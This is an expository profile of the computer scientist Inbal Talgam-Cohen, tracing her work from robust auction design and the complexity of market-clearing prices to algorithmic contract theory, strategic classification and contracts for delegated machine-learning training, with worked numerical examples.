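# Inbal Talgam-Cohen: career and research, from auction theory to contracts for AI

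## Law, computer science and the Stanford thesis on robust markets, to 2016

Inbal Talgam-Cohen is a professor of computer science at Tel Aviv University who studies how payments and rules shape what self-interested people, firms and AI systems do. Her homepage lists algorithmic game theory, the computer science of strategic behaviour, as her main area and contracts for AI as her newest subject.

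Talgam-Cohen's research has drawn on two areas of economic theory throughout her career, mechanism design and contract design. Mechanism design is the design of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested participants with private information to a good outcome. In contract design, a principal delegates a task to an agent whose actions it cannot observe, and sets payments that depend on results so that the agent chooses to act well. Moral hazard is the agent's temptation to save effort or cost because the principal sees only the result.

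Bidders know what a painting is worth to them and can easily misreport it, so an auctioneer who wants honest reports needs rules that remove any gain from lying. A second-price auction does this by having the highest bidder win and pay the second-highest bid. Someone who values the painting at 100 but bids 80 saves nothing if the best rival bid is 60, and loses the chance to buy it for 90 if the best rival bid is 90. A shop owner who hires a salesperson has a different problem, because the owner wants good actions rather than honest reports. Working hard takes effort, and sales also depend on luck, so the owner has to tie pay to sales in a way that makes the effort worthwhile. Talgam-Cohen's doctoral work was about reports and prices, and she turned to contracts later.

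### Training

Talgam-Cohen earned a BSc in computer science and an LLB in law from Tel Aviv University in 2006, according to the university's *Prof. Inbal Talgam Cohen*. She clerked for a year for Justice Esther Hayut of Israel's Supreme Court, according to an earlier version of *Prof. Inbal Talgam Cohen*. She completed her MSc at the Weizmann Institute of Science in 2010 under the theoretical computer scientist Uriel Feige. In her doctoral thesis, *Robust Market Design* (2015), she credits Hayut's economic reasoning about fairness and justice with inspiring her to pursue a PhD. Her later research included work on law and algorithms.

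At Stanford her adviser was Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist who works on algorithms and game theory. In her second year she took a course with the economist Paul Milgrom, which she calls "a turning point in my life", and Milgrom became her mentor and a member of her thesis committee. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics with Milgrom for work on auctions, chaired the committee, and Ramesh Johari and Ashish Goel also served on it. She spent summers as an intern at Microsoft Research and Yahoo! Labs. Her thesis is dated December 2015, and Stanford's library lists it under the same year as *Robust market design*, but her Tel Aviv profile dates the degree to 2016.

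"Robust Market Design: Information and Computation" drops one assumption of classical market theory in each half. The half on revenue drops common knowledge, the assumption that the seller and all the bidders know the probability distribution behind every bidder's private value. The half on welfare drops the assumption that goods are substitutes, like tea and coffee, and allows complements, like bread and butter. A design is robust in this sense if its guarantee holds even though the designer lacks information that standard theory assumes. Wilson had called for this in the 1980s, arguing that traders can plausibly all know the rules of a market but can hardly know one another's beliefs about what everybody wants.

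### Revenue: competition in place of market research

For a single good, Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 what a fully informed seller should do. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) the density. Myerson defined the bidder's virtual value as

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

and proved that expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, then φ(v) = 2v − 1, which turns positive at 1/2. The seller should therefore run a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, below which there is no sale. With one buyer the auction shrinks to a price tag. A price p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is largest at p = 1/2 and comes to 1/4.

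A seller who knows nothing about the distribution might instead find a second buyer of the same kind and run a second-price auction without a reserve. The revenue is then the lower of the two values. Both values exceed x with probability (1 − x)², and adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives an average of 1/3, more than the informed seller earns from one buyer. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that, in general, a plain second-price auction with n + 1 bidders earns at least as much on average as the best possible auction with n. With two uniform buyers, an informed seller would earn 5/12, still more than 1/3, but a third buyer raises the plain auction's revenue to 1/2.

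The theorem requires the bidders' values to be independent draws from one regular distribution, meaning one for which φ(v) never falls as v rises. Most textbook distributions are regular, but those with very long tails are not. The thesis shows why this matters with an example from earlier work by Dhangwatnotai and colleagues. Ten bidders each have a 1 in 100 chance of valuing the good at a million dollars and otherwise value it at nothing. A seller who knows the distribution asks for a million and makes a sale almost 10 per cent of the time. A second-price auction with eleven such bidders earns the million only if at least two of them have the high value, which happens about half a per cent of the time.

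In joint work with Roughgarden and Qiqi Yan, Talgam-Cohen adds a theorem of this kind for several different goods. Her running example is a travel website with m rooms of differing quality and n customers who each need one room. Values shift with the weather and local events, so reliable distributions are hard to obtain. Finding the optimal auction for such a market was itself an open problem, at least among auctions in which each bidder does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do. She and her coauthors prove that the natural extension of the second-price auction earns at least as much on average with m additional bidders as the optimal auction earns without them. Value distributions may differ between rooms, but all customers' values for a given room must come from the same distribution, and values must be independent across customers and rooms.

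The proof starts from the fact that no auction in the original market earns more than m separate second-price auctions would, one for each room, each with n + 1 fresh bidders. It then only has to show that every room in the enlarged market sells for at least the second-highest of n + 1 independent values for it. The extended auction, known as the VCG mechanism, charges each winner for the loss their presence causes others, so a room's price is never below what any bidder left without a room would have paid for it. There are n such bidders, because n + m bidders compete for m rooms.

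The losers, however, are not a fair sample, because losing is evidence of low values. The proof therefore sets one room aside and assigns the other m − 1, leaving n + 1 bidders without one. This assignment doesn't depend on anyone's value for the missing room, so the remaining bidders' values for it are still equivalent to fresh draws. When the room is put back, at most one of these bidders gets a place. At least one of the two who value that room most therefore still loses, and the room's price is at least that bidder's value for it.

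Selling a hundred rooms this way requires a hundred extra customers, who may be hard to attract through advertising. The thesis therefore includes a companion result for sellers who cannot recruit anyone. The seller runs the same auction but sells at most half as many goods as there are buyers, and the bids determine which ones. To prove the guarantee, Talgam-Cohen imagines removing half the buyers, which loses at most half of the achievable revenue, and then bringing them back as the extra bidders. The guarantee depends on how scarce the goods already are. With 100 buyers, the auction secures at least 90 per cent of the optimal revenue for 10 rooms, 50 per cent for 50 rooms and 25 per cent for 100 rooms. The cap has no effect in the first two cases because there are no more than 50 rooms to sell.

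Such a proof is an approximation guarantee, a minimum share of the optimal revenue that holds for every regular distribution. Actual revenue can be as low as that minimum. If a publisher can make unlimited copies of an e-book and every reader values one at almost exactly $1, refusing to serve half of them loses half the possible revenue, and the thesis shows that for identical goods no fixed cap of this sort can guarantee much more than half. The result is best read as a rule for a seller who doesn't know enough about buyers' values to set a price but can limit the quantity sold.

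All this assumes that bidders know what the good is worth to them. Bidders for oil rights do not, because the value depends on what is underground and each company has only its own survey. In the standard model of such interdependent values, which Milgrom and Robert Weber introduced in 1982, each bidder has a private signal, and each bidder's value depends on everyone's signals. Suppose three bidders want a painting with resale value, and each one's value is their own signal plus half the sum of the others'. If their signals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but none of them can work out their own value without the others' information.

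Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean had already designed a mechanism for correlated signals that extracts the entire value of the good as revenue. It relies on bidders knowing the joint distribution of signals, and some bidders end up paying more than they gain. Talgam-Cohen, again with Roughgarden, sets a stronger requirement that no bidder regrets taking part or telling the truth once all signals are public, provided the others were truthful. Under that requirement, a version of Myerson's auction is again optimal if, roughly, the bidder with the highest signal also has the highest virtual value.

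That version still needs the distribution to set its reserve price. In the thesis, Talgam-Cohen removes this requirement by letting a bidder set the reserve, an idea that Dhangwatnotai and colleagues had developed for ordinary private values. With two buyers whose values are uniform, as before, the seller would pick one at random and offer the good to the other at the first one's value. The average revenue is 1/6, two thirds of the 1/4 that a seller who knows the distribution would get from a single buyer. For interdependent values, she proves that a mechanism of this form earns approximately the optimal revenue, but only if the signals are independent and their distributions meet a stricter regularity condition.

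She acknowledges that a mechanism requiring no knowledge of the distributions adds less robustness in the oil example than in the painting example, because a bidder for oil must already know something about the distributions to convert signals into a value. The benchmark is also lower than Crémer and McLean's. It is the best revenue among mechanisms that leave nobody with regrets, which she defends as closer to what a seller could hope to collect.

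### Welfare: why some markets have no clearing prices

The rest of the thesis is about welfare, the total value participants get from the goods. One chapter, written with Roughgarden and Paul Dütting, a later collaborator on contracts, covers auctions with many buyers and many sellers, such as a government's redistribution of radio spectrum. It builds these auctions from two simple rankings, one of buyers and one of sellers, and bounds the lost welfare by a measure of how strongly the participants complement each other. The other chapter, which drew the most attention, has a negative result.

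It is about markets in which each good has a price and people buy what they like. In a Walrasian equilibrium, every consumer gets a bundle they like best at the posted prices, and every good with a positive price is sold. Any such equilibrium maximises welfare. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that one always exists when goods are substitutes in a certain technical sense. When goods are complements, one may not exist. Suppose Ann values bread and butter together at 3 and either alone at nothing, while Bob values either one at 2 and has no use for the other as well. Welfare is highest if Ann gets both, so any equilibrium must give her both. But she will buy them only if their prices add up to at most 3, and Bob will buy neither only if each costs at least 2, so no prices produce an equilibrium.

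Economists had identified markets without clearing prices one type of consumer at a time. In *Why Prices Need Algorithms* (2015), Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen found a common cause in the difficulty of two computational problems. In the demand problem, a consumer looks for their best bundle at given prices. In the welfare problem, a planner who knows everyone's values looks for the best allocation. They proved that if a class of consumers guarantees clearing prices in every market, the demand problem for that class is at least as hard as the welfare problem.

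The argument uses fractional allocations, in which a planner hands out shares of bundles. Ann might get half of the bread-and-butter bundle, and Bob half of the option "bread" and half of the option "butter". The total value is then 1.5 + 1 + 1 = 3.5, more than the 3 that any whole allocation achieves. By a known result, a market has clearing prices exactly when fractional allocations bring no such gain. The fractional problem is enormous, since m goods form 2^m bundles, but a standard optimisation method solves it without listing them all, provided the demand problem can be solved at each set of prices the method proposes. So if clearing prices always exist, anyone who can solve the demand problem quickly can also solve the welfare problem quickly. It follows that a class of consumers with an easy demand problem and a hard welfare problem must contain a market without clearing prices.

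Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen apply this to a market for desserts in which each buyer's values for individual desserts add up until they reach a personal cap. Choosing a buyer's best bundle at given prices is a form of the knapsack problem, which computers solve quickly when the numbers are moderate. Finding the best way to divide the desserts among many buyers is as hard as bin packing, the problem of fitting objects into a limited number of containers, which stays hard even for moderate numbers. Therefore some market of this kind has no clearing prices, though the proof does not construct one or show how common they are.

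The conclusion for the dessert example assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Some of the further results need the stronger conjecture that NP is not contained in coNP, meaning that for some problems every "yes" answer has a short proof but not every "no" answer does. Most complexity theorists believe both conjectures.

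The stronger conjecture is needed when sellers may price bundles as well as single goods. A trivial equilibrium then always exists, in which each consumer faces personal prices equal to their own values, but checking that the seller could not earn more is as hard as the welfare problem. Useful prices should be the same for everyone and easy to verify. Such prices would provide a short proof that no better allocation exists, and the conjecture rules out such proofs for many kinds of complements. For example, if the conjecture holds, common prices on pairs cannot always clear markets in which consumers want at most two goods. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen left open the converse question of whether a new algorithm for the welfare problem would lead to new kinds of equilibrium prices.

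The paper won the best student paper award at EC 2015, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, according to *EC Best Paper Awards* from SIGecom, the economics and computation group of the Association for Computing Machinery. Talgam-Cohen notes in her publication list that it also led to an invited plenary talk at the STOC Theory Fest in 2017. Her thesis won SIGecom's doctoral dissertation award. SIGecom's *Doctoral Dissertation Award* lists her as the winner for 2015, with no honourable mentions. Under the rules in *The SIGecom Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2017), theses are considered in the year after their defence, so 2015 is the year of her defence and the award was presented in 2016.

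## From auctions to contracts at the Technion, 2016 to 2023

After Stanford, Talgam-Cohen returned to Israel and spent 2016 to 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher, hosted jointly by Michal Feldman at Tel Aviv University and Noam Nisan at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She held a Marie Curie fellowship from the European Union and a fellowship from I-CORE, an Israeli programme of research centres. A decade earlier, Feldman, Nisan and Moshe Babaioff had introduced "combinatorial agency", the contract problem of deciding which members of a team to pay for effort. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of research on incentives, traces the computational study of contracts to that work.

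Before Talgam-Cohen took up contracts, she was already working with researchers who later became her coauthors on the subject. According to DBLP's bibliography of her publications, the double-auction paper with Paul Dütting and Roughgarden appeared in 2014, and a paper with Feldman and two others on markets for bundles of goods followed in 2015.

One of Talgam-Cohen's postdoctoral papers, *The Competition Complexity of Auctions* (Eden, Feldman and colleagues, 2016), continued her thesis's work on extra bidders as a substitute for market research. In the thesis, each customer wanted a single hotel room. Here she and her coauthors studied additive bidders, who can use every good and value a set at the sum of its parts. They proved that when n additive bidders compete for m goods, adding n + 2m − 2 more is enough for a plain second-price auction for each good to earn at least as much on average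 as the best possible auction with the original n. The conditions on the distributions are the same as in the thesis. Independence between goods is essential, since without it there are markets with two goods in which no number of extra bidders is enough.

The number of goods matters because a seller can often earn more by bundling them. Suppose one buyer values each of 100 goods at a random amount between 0 and 1. Selling them separately at the best price of 1/2 earns 25 on average. The total value is much more predictable than the individual values, so the buyer will almost always accept a price of 44 for the whole set, which earns about 43 on average. The formula gives 199 extra bidders here, but two are enough. With three bidders, a second-price auction earns an average of 1/2 per good, or 50 in all, which equals the average total value of the goods to the single buyer. The formula gives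 a much higher number because it holds for every regular distribution.

It was also higher than necessary. In *Optimal (and Benchmark-Optimal) Competition Complexity for Additive Buyers over Independent Items*, Beyhaghi and Weinberg (2018) proved a bound of n(ln(1 + m/n) + 2). For 10 bidders and 1,000 goods, this lowers the figure from 2,008 to 66. For markets with fewer goods than bidders, *Settling the Competition Complexity of Additive Buyers over Independent Items* (2024) proved that the number needed in the worst case grows in proportion to √(nm).

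### Paying for hidden effort

Talgam-Cohen joined the Technion in Haifa as an assistant professor of computer science in September 2018, according to Tel Aviv University. A month earlier she had released her first paper on contracts, *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018). In it, she and her coauthors thank Feldman for "enlightening conversations" and remark that computer scientists had paid far less attention to contracts than to auctions, although Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström had won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for contract theory. The paper appeared at the EC conference in 2019. In a tutorial there, *Contract Theory*, Duetting and Talgam-Cohen (2019) presented the subject as a candidate for the next big application of algorithmic game theory.

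In the standard model, an agent chooses one of n actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads with probability qᵢⱼ to outcome j, which brings the principal a reward rⱼ. A contract is a list of payments tⱼ from the principal to the agent, one for each outcome. Under limited liability, no payment can be negative, so the agent never owes the principal money. The agent picks the action that maximizes expected payment minus cost, while the principal wants to maximize expected reward minus expected payment.

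Suppose a principal hires an agent for a project that is worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 if the agent makes no effort. Effort costs the agent 1 and raises the probability to 0.6. A principal who pays nothing gets no effort and earns 2 on average. A flat fee doesn't help, because the agent collects it either way. If the principal instead offers a linear contract, a fixed share α of the reward, effort raises the agent's expected pay from 2α to 6α. The increase covers the cost of effort if α is at least 1/4. With a share of 1/4, the project brings in 6 on average, of which the agent receives 1.5 and the principal keeps 4.5. The agent is then indifferent between working and not working, and is assumed to choose the option that is better for the principal.

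By the same calculation, the share that makes the agent indifferent between any two actions is the difference in their costs divided by the difference in their expected rewards.

The agent in this example ends up with 0.5 more than the effort costs because of limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 5. The agent would then own the whole reward, make the effort and break even, and the principal would receive the entire surplus. Dütting and colleagues rule this out as unrealistic, since a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner.

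### How good is a fixed share?

When the only outcomes are success and failure, and failure is worth nothing, the best linear contract is also the best contract of any kind. With more outcomes, it usually is not. A computer can find the optimal contract by working out the cheapest payments that make the agent choose each action, then picking the action that leaves the principal with the most. The result can be very odd. In one of the paper's examples, which has six outcomes worth between 1 and 5.2, the optimal contract pays the agent about 3.93 for an outcome worth 5, about 2.04 for one worth 5.1 and nothing for one worth 5.2. It pays nothing for the best outcome because only a costlier action, which the principal does not want the agent to take, can produce it. A salesperson on such a contract would have a reason to hide or cancel orders.

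Commissions are far more common in practice, and Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen tried to explain why. They first consider a principal who knows what each action costs and the average revenue it brings in, but not the probability of each outcome. In this setting, they prove that some linear contract gives the principal the best worst-case payoff among all contracts with limited liability.

The project above shows why, if it can also end in a partial success worth 5. If outcomes are all or nothing, a bonus of 2.5 paid only for full success works as well as the 1/4 share. But effort could also reach its average of 6 by producing a partial success with probability 0.8 and a full one with probability 0.2. The agent then has the same chance of the bonus with or without effort, so the agent makes none and the principal gets 1.5. The 1/4 share still gives the principal 4.5, because under a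 linear contract each side's expected share depends only on the average outcome.

The general proof uses a straight line between the payments for the worst and best outcomes. If the contract pays more than the line for some outcome in between, there are probabilities under which the action the principal wants often produces that outcome, and the principal overpays. If it pays less, there are probabilities under which only the other actions produce that outcome, so the principal saves nothing. Either way, a contract that follows the line does at least as well, and removing any fixed payment makes it linear and no more expensive. Contracts that pay less for the best outcome than for the worst need a separate argument. The economist Gabriel Carroll had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 for a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions completely and others not at all.

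The theorem is robust design in the sense of the thesis, and Dütting and his coauthors credit research on auctions without known distributions as a source of their methods. A seller who lacks this knowledge can bring in more bidders, but a principal with a single agent has no competition to rely on and needs to know the averages and costs. Mistakes about these can be expensive. If effort in the example costs 1.1 instead of 1, a share of 1/4 no longer induces it, and the principal earns 1.5, less than from paying nothing. Offering too much is safer than offering too little, since a share of 0.3 induces effort and still leaves the principal 4.2. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, make the same point about learning a good share by trial and error, where a share that is slightly too high reduces the principal's earnings only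 slightly.

A principal who knows all the probabilities can do better than a linear contract, and the rest of the 2018 paper examines how much better. With n actions, the best linear contract earns at least 1/n of the optimal payoff, and for every n there are cases in which it earns hardly more. The following example has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different outcome.

| Action | Reward | Cost to agent | Surplus | Smallest share that induces it | Left for principal |
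|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

No linear contract earns the principal more than 1, but a contract that pays 97.2 for the outcome worth 100, and nothing otherwise, earns 2.8. If rewards grow by a larger factor at each step, the ratio between these two earnings approaches 3, and with n actions it approaches n.

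The best contract can earn the principal at most n times as much as the best linear contract. When the agent's share is just large enough to move the agent up to the next action, the agent gains nothing from the move, so the principal gets all the additional surplus. The principal's payoff at that share is therefore at least as large as the additional surplus. The additional surpluses from all the steps add up to the whole surplus of the best action. There are at most n steps, so at least one of the linear contracts must earn at least 1/n of the total.

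A guarantee of one tenth is weak for an employer whose staff can choose among ten actions. The paper's other bounds are more informative, because they limit the loss to roughly the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected rewards, or between the highest and lowest costs. A linear contract can therefore do very badly only if the agent has many actions and both rewards and costs vary enormously, as in the table. Dütting and colleagues argue that few popular models have all these features. They also show that any contract that never pays less for a better outcome, linear or not, can lose a factor of n − 1.

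Other researchers had found that when agents differ in ways the principal cannot see, linear contracts can fall short by a factor that grows with the number of agent types, even if each agent has only two actions. Talgam-Cohen and her coauthors responded with *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022), which proves that linear contracts are close to optimal if the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's type.

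### When nobody can compute the best contract

The method for finding an optimal contract goes through every possible outcome, and there may be far too many. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) give the example of a company that hires an agent to sell several products. At each level of effort, each product has a certain probability of selling, independently of the others. An outcome is the set of products sold, so with 30 products there are more than a billion possible outcomes.

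The optimisation method that the thesis applied to bundles can handle such numbers if a computer can solve a smaller problem at each step. For contracts, that problem is to find the set of sales that is the strongest evidence that the agent took the desired action rather than another. It is NP-hard even with only three actions, so no fast algorithm can always solve it unless P = NP. Finding the exact optimal contract is also NP-hard, even when the number of actions is small and fixed.

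An approximate answer to the smaller question can be computed, however, and it is good enough if the agent is willing to overlook small gains. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen call a contract δ-incentive compatible if the agent could gain at most δ by switching to another action. In the example of the project worth 10, an agent who overlooks gains of up to 0.1 would make the effort for a share of 0.225 instead of 0.25. For any fixed number of actions, their algorithm quickly finds a δ-incentive compatible contract that earns the principal at least as much as the best contract under which the agent gains nothing by switching.

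With an unlimited number of actions, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal payoff, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The proof translates logical formulas into contract problems. If all the conditions in a formula can hold at once, the principal can capture the entire surplus, but if at most about seven eighths of them can, a fixed part of the surplus is out of reach. An algorithm that approximated the optimal contract well enough could therefore tell the two kinds of formula apart, which is known to be NP-hard. The problem remains hard when the agent is allowed a tiny δ. But for any constant δ, however small, a computer can quickly find a linear contract that secures a fixed fraction of the whole surplus, with the fraction depending on δ.

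The usefulness of these positive results depends on whether agents really pass up small gains. To support this assumption, the paper cites evidence that employees put in more effort than their pay requires, and the argument that people may follow a recommended action if working out a better one is too much trouble. Software agents may be less likely to pass up such gains. In *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024) consider it reasonable to assume that programmed AI agents are "hyper-rational" in a way that people are not.

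The 2020 paper also identifies a difficulty that did not arise in Talgam-Cohen's earlier work on auctions. In a contract problem, an outcome both has value to the principal and provides evidence of what the agent did. A very rare outcome that only hard work can produce may deserve a large payment because it is evidence of that work, but a principal who learns from past cases may never have seen it. Dütting and colleagues prove that finding a near-optimal contract from samples requires strong assumptions, such as a minimum probability for every outcome that can occur.

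### ALGOCONTRACT and the survey

An early Israel Science Foundation grant, number 336/18, supported the complexity paper, which also lists Talgam-Cohen as a Taub Fellow. In 2022 she received a Google Research Scholar Award and the Henry Taub Prize, according to Tel Aviv University. That November, Technion's *Inbal Talgam-Cohen Awarded ERC Starting Grant* (2022) announced her grant from the European Research Council, which is for scientists setting up their own groups. In 2023 she won the Wolf Foundation's Krill Prize for research in theoretical computer science, according to Technion's *Krill prize to Prof. Inbal Talgam Cohen* (2023). She moved to Tel Aviv University the same year but remains a visiting member of the Technion's faculty.

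The European grant funds ALGOCONTRACT, a project that runs from 2023 to 2028. The project starts from the observation that people carry out the outputs of algorithms as well as supplying the inputs, according to *From algorithmic game theory and mechanism design to algorithmic contract design*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. For example, a platform may match a client with the right freelancer and still get poor work. The project aims to create a theory of payments for such actions, comparable to the existing theory of how to get people to report information truthfully.

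The project description lists five difficulties. Optimal contracts can be hard to compute when agents have many possible actions, and they can be unintuitive and brittle, as the papers from 2018 and 2020 had shown. A single contract may not suit a varied group of agents, and contracts from several principals can undermine one another. Talgam-Cohen had published on both problems in 2021, with Tal Alon and others. Traditional forms of contract may also be too weak, so the project looks for new ones. Its intended applications include freelancing platforms and digital healthcare.

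The 2024 survey with Dütting and Feldman, written as part of the project, covers the new field in 200 pages. The journal volume is dated 2024, but her CV lists the survey under 2025. The survey distinguishes contract design from information design, in which the informed party moves first and chooses what to reveal. Talgam-Cohen has also worked on information design with Yakov Babichenko, Haifeng Xu and her first PhD student, Konstantin Zabarnyi. The four published their first joint paper on the subject in 2021, and Zabarnyi completed his thesis on it at the Technion in 2024.

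The survey also returns to the problem of paying a team, which Feldman and Nisan had helped to introduce. Suppose a project worth 10 succeeds with probability 0.6 if one of two equally able workers makes an effort, with probability 0.7 if both do, and never if neither does. Effort costs each of them 0.3. A principal who wants one worker can offer 5 per cent of the reward and keep 5.7. If the principal wants both, each worker's effort adds only 0.1 to the probability of success, so each needs a 30 per cent share, which leaves the principal 2.8. The principal therefore does better with one worker, even though the second would add more value than their effort costs. For larger teams, Dütting and colleagues report that choosing the best set of workers is NP-hard even if their contributions add up, although in that case a fast algorithm can come as close to the optimum as the principal likes.

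## Machine learning with self-interested participants, 2021 to 2024

While developing the theory of contracts at the Technion, Talgam-Cohen began working with Nir Rosenfeld, a machine learning researcher in the same faculty. Their first joint papers were about people who react strategically to a trained algorithm. In a later paper, they returned to contracts to study firms that cut corners when they train an algorithm for a client.

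### Applicants who change their features

Strategic classification is machine learning in which the people being classified change their features to get a better decision. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants, and those with a true score of at least 600 will repay. Applicants can add up to 50 points through tricks unrelated to repayment, such as holding several credit cards. If the bank approves everyone who shows a score of 600, applicants with true scores as low as 550 will get loans. If it requires 650 instead, only applicants with a true score of at least 600 can qualify, although those below 650 must use the tricks to do so. Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in 2016 and proposed a learning method that anticipates such behaviour.

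Some changes are real improvements, as when a student studies for an exam. In a project description for the Technion, Talgam-Cohen wrote that a robust classifier should encourage only such changes. She had already worked on evaluation rules for several agents in a 2020 paper with Tal Alon, Ariel Procaccia and two others. Dütting and colleagues treat the exam as a contract problem without money, because the grading rule, like a payment rule, determines where people put their effort.

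The bar of 650 in the example works because applicants know it. In practice, lenders keep their scoring rules secret, and applicants try to infer them from other people's results. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the country's main credit score. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked whether a robust rule still protects a firm that keeps the rule secret.

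Suppose applicants estimate the bar at 648. Those with true scores from 600 to 647 raise them to 648, those at 648 and 649 do nothing because they think they already qualify, and the bank turns them all down. If the estimate is 652 instead, the bank loses only the applicants at 600 and 601, who believe the bar is out of reach. A small error can change the decision for a large group, and an estimate just below the bar leads to as many rejections as one far below it.

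Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the firm's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule. In their model, everyone whose outcome changes because of secrecy is denied instead of approved. Each denial is a new mistake if the person would have repaid, and corrects a mistake otherwise. The corrections cannot outnumber the mistakes the firm makes under transparency. If secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice that many people, most of the changes must be new mistakes, so the price is positive.

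The experiments used simulated applicants. In one, scores followed a normal distribution, half the population qualified, and applicants could raise their scores by up to two standard deviations. When each applicant had seen only a few earlier decisions, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. The increase fell to about 30 points and levelled off there once applicants had seen around 100 decisions, even though their estimates of the rule by then matched the real rule for almost everyone.

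Another experiment used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, with six features such as available credit and length of credit history. A standard classifier was 84 per cent accurate when nobody manipulated their features, and Hardt's robust method was nearly as accurate when applicants knew the rule. Keeping the rule secret lowered the robust method's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had little information, roughly half of the creditworthy ones were rejected but would have been approved under an open rule.

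Prosper also had a social network, which Ghalme and colleagues used to simulate what each applicant could learn from friends. In the simulation, one applicant who already qualified misjudged the rule because almost all of her contacts had been unsuccessful. She changed her features and lost the loan. Keeping the rule secret thus favours people with many useful contacts.

These percentages are evidence that the mechanism can matter with realistic data, but they don't measure how much secrecy would hurt an actual lender. The data contain no record of how applicants manipulated their features, and the "correct" decisions came from Prosper's own risk grades rather than from repayments. Secrecy can also reduce the firm's errors, as it did in a simulation with two overlapping groups. The firm in the model trains its classifier as if applicants knew the rule. If it could predict what they would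 guess, it could train against those guesses instead, so secrecy hurts the firm here largely because it can't predict how people will react.

Later research has both supported and qualified the case against secrecy. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) proves that hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes when it judges applicants one after another and they respond to a weighted average of past rules. But Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, show that full disclosure is not always best. In their model, a firm announces several possible rules and commits to using one of them. An employer might say that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so that only candidates who are good at both, or can become so with little effort, are sure to pass.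 The right amount of ambiguity can make decisions more accurate than they would be if nobody changed any features. Because the firm chooses the ambiguity, it can anticipate how people will respond, assuming they prepare for the worst case.

In *Strategic Representation*, Nair, Ghalme and colleagues (2022) reversed the roles by having a booking site pick which true facts about a hotel to show, while a user learns to choose well despite the selection. They found that even a little learning can help the user a great deal.

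### Paying for a well-trained classifier

A hospital that wants an algorithm to decide which patients to admit may pay a specialist firm to train it. The hospital can test the finished classifier but cannot see how many examples the firm collected or how carefully it labelled them. A disappointing test result may come from a small dataset or from bad luck with a large one. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) analysed this as moral hazard. The firm's hidden action is the size of the training set, and the outcome is the number of test cases the classifier gets right.

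In Talgam-Cohen's earlier papers, the principal wanted to keep as much of the reward as possible. The client here wants the most accurate classifier it can get on a fixed budget and places no value on leftover money. The best contract for a given training effort is therefore the one with the smallest maximum payment.

Suppose a small dataset costs the firm €5,000 and a large one €15,000, with the following chances of each test result.

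| Accuracy in the test | Small dataset | Large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Above 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the client can pay at most €25,000, it might offer nothing for the lowest band, half for the middle one and the full amount for the highest. The firm would then earn €17,500 on average with the large dataset and €8,750 with the small one, a difference of only €8,750. But if the client pays the full €25,000 for any accuracy of at least 80 per cent, the averages are €22,500 and €12,500, a difference of €10,000, which is just enough to make the large dataset worthwhile.

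This threshold contract is the best one possible because it pays the maximum for every result that is more likely with the large dataset, and nothing for the others. Paying for a result below 80 per cent would mostly reward the small dataset, and holding money back for a better result would weaken the incentive. For two actions with costs c₁ and c₂ and outcome distributions f₁ and f₂, Saig and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient budget is

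B = (c₂ − c₁) / ‖f₂ − f₁‖

The denominator is the total variation distance, which is the sum of f₂ − f₁ over the results that the larger dataset makes more likely. Here it is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and 10,000 divided by 0.4 is 25,000. The client needs more money when the two distributions are more alike.

A statistician trying to infer from the test result which dataset the firm had used would choose the same cut-off. The statistician would then mistake a small dataset for a large one with probability 0.5 and a large one for a small one with probability 0.1. These probabilities add up to 0.6, the lowest sum any rule can achieve. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, identifies the best test between two hypotheses in this sense. Saig and colleagues prove that optimal contracts correspond exactly to optimal tests. Dividing the payments in an optimal contract by the budget gives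 an optimal test, and multiplying an optimal test by the right budget gives an optimal contract. Earlier economists had noticed that contracts resemble statistical inference, but had not connected them to the power of tests in this way. The result also yields a new proof of the lemma.

With more than two possible dataset sizes, the best contract may include intermediate payments, and finding the cheapest all-or-nothing contract is NP-hard. A threshold is still optimal if higher accuracy is always stronger evidence of a larger dataset and the probability of a good result rises with spending at a diminishing rate.

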